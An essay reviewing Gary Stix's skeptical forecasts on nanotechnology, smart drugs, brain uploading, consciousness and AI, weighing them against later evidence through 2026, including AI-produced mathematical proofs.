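The physicist Richard Jones, who is unrelated to the earlier Jones in this dispute but shared his doubts, criticized Drexler's designs more patiently than Smalley had. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, published on Soft Machines, he objected that many vital parts of the designs remained "black boxes". He also thought that Drexler had scaled down ordinary machinery without enough regard for how strongly surfaces stick together and how much heat shakes things at that scale. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied to a later article of his that several of these problems were well-known research challenges, "not showstoppers". They may be right, but it is hard to predict when the technology will arrive while those problems remain unsolved.

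Experimenters have made some progress. In 2003 a team at Osaka University used a microscope's tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and press another into a gap, by mechanical contact alone, so the "sticky fingers" problem does not always prevent an atom's release. In 2012 researchers in Australia built a transistor around one precisely placed phosphorus atom. In 2013 chemists in Manchester made a molecule that moves along a thread and joins amino acids in order, like a crude ribosome, although each bond takes hours. The most progress has been on the first step of Drexler's route, designing new proteins, for which David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

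As of late 2026, 40 years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has shown a working assembler. In *Nanotech engines of hyperbole*, Merkle forecast real results in maybe twenty years. That time has passed, but his forecast was conditional on the right decisions, and no government ever paid for the large engineering project that Drexler wanted. Some of the benefits have come without assemblers. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) notes that computers can now recognise faces, one of the goals in Feynman's 1959 talk.

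Foresight set a test with its $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize, which requires a working robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres on a side, and a calculating device half that size. Nobody has won it. A result that answered Smalley would have to go further. A machine working without a liquid would have to follow a computer file to build a stiff object of several thousand atoms, using many different reactions and with a measured error rate. The object would have to be a tool that could do the same job. No failure could prove that assemblers are impossible, but if chemists tried several hundred of the proposed reactions and only a handful worked reliably, Smalley's short list would be hard to dispute.

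## Smart drugs, uploaded brains and thinking machines

Stix thought enthusiasts claimed more than the evidence supported in several fields, including nanotechnology, drugs for cognitive enhancement and brain uploading. In 2025 he told Feltman that his verdict on the last two had been "largely negative".

### Pills for healthy people

Stix's October 2009 feature *Turbocharging the Brain* is mostly about drugs that doctors already prescribed. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) and the amphetamine Adderall treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil (Provigil) keeps people with certain sleep disorders awake. Many healthy people took them too. According to US government data from 2007, more than 1.6 million people had used prescription stimulants without a medical reason in the previous year.

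In 2008 a group of ethicists and neuroscientists argued in *Nature* that healthy adults should be able to take such drugs if they proved safe and effective enough. They put enhancers in the same category as education and good health habits. One of them, the bioethicist John Harris, later added that a drug safe enough for children should be safe enough for adults. Scientific American's *Smarter on Drugs* also argues that since nobody objects when people are born with brain chemistry that gives them superb memories, nobody should object when others get the same result from a pill. This is a good answer to the complaint that enhancement is cheating, but it assumes that the pill works.

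Stix doubted that the older smart drugs helped much, concluding that they "may produce only marginal benefits over consuming a double espresso". In the 1940s, British and American researchers found that people on amphetamines thought they were doing very well on tests, but on most tasks they scored no better than people on caffeine. In 1997 a Cambridge team found that methylphenidate improved planning and spatial memory in rested young men, but not attention or verbal fluency. In 2003 the same researchers gave modafinil to 60 healthy men and again found gains on only a few measures. Methylphenidate helped people with poor working memory more than those whose working memory was already good.

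Stix was no more hopeful about new smart drugs. Helicon Therapeutics had received more than $100 million to develop memory drugs but had not yet got one into a late-stage trial. The neurobiologist Alcino Silva told him about genetically altered mice that learned simple things faster than normal but couldn't complete a complicated puzzle.

In December 2011 Stix wrote about a possible reason for such trade-offs in a Scientific American blog post, *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter*. It discusses a paper by the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig, who asked why evolution hasn't already given us more attention or memory if more would be so useful. They answered that too much of either has drawbacks, since a person who concentrates too hard misses what is going on nearby. Stix gave the example of a student who takes a pill to study, gets up for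 a glass of water and spends two days replacing the kitchen plumbing. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because failing to notice one's surroundings was much more dangerous for our ancestors, who had to watch for predators, than it is for someone in a library.

Later trials mostly support him. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of single doses in healthy, rested adults. Methylphenidate improved performance by about 0.21 standard deviations overall, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Modafinil's effect was 0.12, enough to reach about the 55th, and dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues tested the same three drugs on a task closer to real work. They gave 40 volunteers each drug and a placebo on different days and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit under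 a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and moved more items around, but their solutions were worse. Those who did best on the placebo tended to lose the most.

Stix told Feltman that cognitive enhancement was "very overblown and overrated". That is a fair description of the talk about smart pills, though methylphenidate and modafinil do have small effects in pooled trials. Most of those trials tested single doses, so they provide little evidence about the effects of taking the drugs for years.

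### Copying a mind

Stix was harsher about uploading. People who expect it usually assume that memories and personality are physically stored in the brain, mainly in the connections between nerve cells. The Christian Century's *Synthetic immortality* attributes this assumption to the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who plans to have his own brain preserved. If it is true, a good enough map of the connections contains the person. In Popular Science's *The Neuroscientist Who Wants To Upload Humanity To A Computer*, Randal Koene explained the remaining steps, which are to reduce the brain's activity to computations and then reproduce those in code. He compared the result to a PC emulating a Macintosh.

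The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that all this would happen within decades. In *An argument for the scientific and technical plausibility of mind uploading*, Hayworth (2015) defended a more modest claim, much harder to refute, about what one can reasonably assume will be possible in the distant future.

Stix first wrote about these subjects at length in *Jacking into the Brain* (Scientific American, November 2008). He called transferring a whole self "nothing more than a prop for fiction writers" and spent most of the article on an easier problem, writing a book into someone's memory. Even that was impossible at the time, because nobody knew the code that nerve cells use. The code might lie in how often a cell fires, the exact timing between its spikes, or the changing pattern across many cells. John Donoghue of Brown University told him that a book's contents would involve a very large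 number of cells across a wide area, and that no one could get all of them to store the right connections.

Stix returned to uploading on December 5, 2011, in *Will You Live Forever or until Your Next Software Release*, a Scientific American post about the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's book *Connectome*. A connectome is a complete map of a brain's connections. The two main difficulties Seung raised were that a dead brain might not keep its fine structure until somebody could scan it, and that the map might leave out something essential, because cells may also influence one another outside their known connections. In the worst case, a faithful copy would have to simulate every atom, which Seung thought was impossible unless one's descendants survived for "galactic time scales".

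Stix liked the book but couldn't understand why Seung hadn't ended with "a blanket condemnation of a seemingly absurd endeavor". He e-mailed Seung to ask whether uploading would ever happen. Seung wouldn't say, because he thought nobody could predict events so far off and his opinion was no better than anyone else's. Later that week, in the post about Ritalin, Stix called uploading "akin to a cargo cult-like religion", the same comparison that had got him into trouble over nanotechnology fifteen years earlier.

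Seung's answer was the better one. His objections show that uploading is far beyond current science and might be impossible, but not that it is absurd. One of the difficulties, preserving the brain, has also become smaller. The Brain Preservation Foundation, which Seung advised, offered a prize for preserving the fine structure of a mammal's brain. A team won the first part with a rabbit's brain in 2016 and the rest with a pig's in 2018. Their method uses a chemical fixative that rules out reviving the brain, so it would be useful only for scanning. Nobody has shown that they can read a memory from a brain preserved this way.

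Stix told Feltman in 2025 that people don't know how to upload a brain. His separate point that nobody can yet map the brain's 100 trillion connections is a stronger reason for doubt, because proponents of uploading say they would need at least that map.

The best wiring diagram of an adult brain capable of complex behaviour is that of the fruit fly, which a large collaboration published in October 2024. It shows about 140,000 nerve cells and 50 million connections. A human brain has about two million times as many connections. In 2025 another collaboration published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about the size of a grain of sand, with some 500 million connections. Harvard and Google researchers described a similar-sized piece of human brain in 2024. The data took up 1.4 million gigabytes, and the piece was roughly a millionth of a whole brain. As of late 2026, nobody seems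 to have published a complete map of a mouse brain, which Seung had hoped to see within ten years of his book.

Even a complete map of a brain's wiring may not be enough to copy it. Biologists have had one for a tiny roundworm since 1986, and they still can't simulate everything the worm does. But a simple computer model of the fly's brain, built in 2024 from little more than the wiring and the type of signal each cell sends, correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding. A wiring diagram therefore contains a good deal of information about behaviour, at least in a fly, though no one knows whether it contains enough to copy a person.

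### Consciousness and "mini brains"

Even a copy that talked like the original might not have any experiences. Stix called consciousness the "holy grail" of neuroscience and told Feltman that it would probably take "generations and generations" to understand what produces it.

His main evidence was a bet that the neuroscientist Christof Koch made with the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998. Koch bet that within 25 years researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness, meaning brain activity that reliably goes with it. Stix covered the outcome in *2023's Mind-Bending Revelations in the Brain Sciences*. At a conference at New York University in June 2023, Koch conceded, handed over a case of fine wine, and promised to look at the question again in another 25 years. The conference also presented experiments that tested two leading theories of consciousness, and Stix reported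 general agreement that both needed a lot more work.

The bet was about a signature, which is easier to find than an explanation. If researchers couldn't find a signature in 25 years, it is reasonable to expect a long wait for an explanation. Stix's other reason, the number of connections in the brain, is less persuasive. A gas contains far more molecules than a brain has connections, yet physicists can explain its pressure without following each one. Consciousness may be different, but the number of connections alone doesn't show that it will be hard to explain. Not everyone expects an explanation. In 2011, Stix quoted the biologist Sydney Brenner as saying that consciousness "will never be solved but will disappear", because people in fifty years would wonder what the question had meant.

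Stix was much more definite about organoids. He liked them as a research tool because they can reveal things that mice can't, such as how the Zika virus leads to babies with small heads. Asked whether they were conscious, he said they largely were not, "in any sense", though he mentioned some tantalizing experiments. To explain why, he cited Jürgen Knoblich's 2017 article, which put the probability that a lab-grown brain will develop a mind at "nil". Knoblich argued that a conscious being must use information from its senses to build an internal model of reality, and organoids cannot see or hear.

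Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* describes one of the experiments that raised this question. In 2019, Alysson Muotri's laboratory reported that its organoids had produced coordinated waves of electrical activity like those of premature babies. The waves continued for months, until the team ended the experiment. Such waves are one property of a conscious brain, but they are weak evidence that the organoids have the others.

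Stix, then, is very probably right about today's organoids. In Braingeneers' *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (2025), the neuroscientist Kenneth Kosik agrees that current ones fall far short of consciousness, but he thinks future ones may need ethical care. Knoblich, by contrast, ruled out a mind "even in the far future". Knoblich's argument depends on organoids having no senses, but in 2021 researchers in Germany grew some with simple eye structures that responded to light. Ruling out consciousness entirely is also hard to justify while nobody knows what produces it. Matthew Owen, a philosopher of mind interviewed by Undark (2025), treats the question as open.

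### Artificial intelligence, 2011 to 2023

Stix wrote about AI only occasionally. He covered the Chicago police's neural network in 1994, and in May 2011 he reported from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) 150th-anniversary symposium on the question "Whatever happened to AI?"

The mood was gloomy. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio said the problem of making an intelligent machine was still "wide open" and that it was time to try again. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, asked why there were no robots to send into Japan's damaged nuclear reactors. He thought robotics had gone wrong after the 1970s. Noam Chomsky criticized programs that learn language from statistical patterns in text. He said they might approximate the data but ignored the structure underneath, and he knew of no other science that counted this as success.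 Stix added little opinion of his own but acknowledged some progress, such as IBM's chess and quiz-show computers.

The speakers agreed on the need for more basic research joining AI to neuroscience. None of the remarks Stix selected mentioned neural networks, though the work that would revive the field was already several years old. He turned to that work in June 2016 in a one-paragraph notice, *Want to Know about Deep Learning and AI?* (Stix, 2016). He called Yoshua Bengio one of the "Canadian wizzes" who had revived neural networks, and he referred readers to Bengio's article in the same issue.

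That article, Scientific American's *Springtime for AI*, gives Bengio's views, not Stix's. It explains that a deep network passes an image or a sentence through many layers, each of which picks out something more abstract than the last. Many researchers had thought such networks were hopeless to train because training would get stuck on a mediocre solution. Bengio and his colleagues found that in a large enough network, most of the solutions it gets stuck on are nearly as good as the best one. Graphics chips made for video games sped up training about tenfold, and huge collections of labelled examples accounted for much of the remaining progress.

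Poggio was right about the brain in one respect. Neural networks began as a model of nerve cells in the 1940s, and in Quanta Magazine's *AI is nothing like a brain and that's ok* (2025) he calls that model, in a sense, the first artificial neural network. But the later gains owed at least as much to computing power and data. Chomsky's view held up less well, because the method he dismissed turned out to work. In Complexity's *The relationship between language and thought*, the psychologist Gary Lupyan points out that large language models write grammatical, coherent prose although nobody gave them rules of grammar. Chomsky can still say that this doesn't explain how children learn to speak from far less language.

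In late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Stix wrote that AI had changed how experts thought about biological intelligence. His annual round-up of brain science described a system at the University of Texas at Austin that combined a brain scanner with a language model. The researchers trained it on recordings of a person's brain activity while the person listened to stories, and it could then work out the rough gist of what the person was hearing from new scans. He also described a study of professional Go players, who improved their games after a computer beat Lee Sedol in 2016 by studying moves that no human had played before. Stix mentioned the debate over machines that might surpass the human brain, but he seems never to have published a view on AI risk, alignment or regulation.

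His other piece on AI that year, Scientific American's *How To Keep AI From Stealing the Sound of Your Voice*, describes AntiFake, a tool from Washington University in St. Louis that protects recordings against voice cloning. The article first appeared in the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, and Scientific American's website also lists it under Silke Hahn. AntiFake distorts a recording slightly, so that people still recognise the voice but cloning software picks up the wrong features. In tests against five speech synthesizers, it protected the voice 95 percent of the time, but those were the cloning tools of 2023, and the developers expected to have to keep adapting. Science News Explores' *A new tool could guard against deepfake voice scams* adds that listeners can hear background noise in the protected files.

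### Thinking without words

In October 2024 Scientific American published *You Don't Need Words to Think*, Stix's interview with the MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko. The interview is about whether people need language to think, but it also contains a claim about AI that can now be tested.

Fedorenko started out believing that they do. She had taken Chomsky's class as an undergraduate, and Zimmer (2024) reports Chomsky's view that a severe deficit of language will mean a "severe deficit of thought". Fedorenko looked for a brain region that handles nested structures of every kind, in sentences as well as in mathematics and music, but didn't find one.

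Her first line of evidence comes from global aphasia. People with this condition have massive damage to the left side of the brain and can neither produce nor understand language. Researchers can still test them by giving instructions without words, as they do with infants and animals. Contrary to Chomsky's prediction, some of these patients can solve maths problems and logic puzzles and work out what another person believes.

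The second comes from brain scans. The exact location of the language areas varies between people, so Fedorenko spent years developing a short task that finds them in each individual. She then gives the person sudoku, a memory task or a planning problem and looks at blood flow in those areas, which have been "basically silent" in dozens of studies. McGovern Institute (2025) quotes her more recent description of the language network as "basically a glorified parser", with the thinking going on elsewhere.

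Stix wrote in his introduction that the jury was "no longer out". That is about right for adults, since even one patient who reasons well without language shows that it is possible. The evidence doesn't cover childhood, however, because the patients had language for most of their lives before they lost it. Fedorenko says that people learn most of what they know through language, so a person who never had it might think quite differently.

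She then drew a parallel with AI, telling Stix that large language models "such as GPT-2 and its successors" handle language very well but are "not so good at thinking". That fits the idea that a language system alone doesn't produce thought. Her group and others were trying to connect language models to separate problem-solving systems, such as a maths app, to study how the two might work together.

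This was a fair description of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Proust among the Machines*, Koch (2019) typed the opening of his own article into a language model, probably GPT-2 judging from his description, and got back something like a daydreaming freshman's memory of an introductory lecture. But the description was already doubtful for GPT-2's successors by the time of the interview, a month after OpenAI had released its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

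Two years later, that claim is wrong. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 372 new results from an internal model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them came from one AI agent given one prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems posed at about 4,000. Of the 372 released results, 63 percent were full solutions and 27 percent settled special cases.

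Later that month OpenAI's AI proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that a wave can focus very sharply but only briefly, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019 and that the AI proof covers all dimensions. The key step in the proof was constructing a new auxiliary equation, which takes thinking in any ordinary sense of the word.

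The proof didn't come from the sort of hybrid Fedorenko described, either. The model found it a day before OpenAI put it into Lean, a program that checks every step, so Lean only confirmed the reasoning.

This doesn't affect the evidence from patients with aphasia, whose abilities don't depend on what computers can do, but it removes the support that Fedorenko thought language models gave her view. Someone who agrees with her could reply that the newer models are no longer pure language systems, because developers also reward them for solving problems with checkable answers, and this training may have produced separate machinery for reasoning inside the same network. That could be true, but unless somebody can find that machinery, strong reasoning in language models has to count at least a little against her view if weak reasoning counted in its favour.

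In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the kind of test that Fedorenko uses on people to find which units in several language models respond most to language. When they switched off a small share of those units, the models became much worse at language, somewhat as a stroke can cause aphasia. They also found units specialised for reasoning in some models, but the results varied a lot between models. The most helpful experiment for Fedorenko would be to switch off the language units in a model that can prove theorems, then give it a maths problem that it can read and answer without words.
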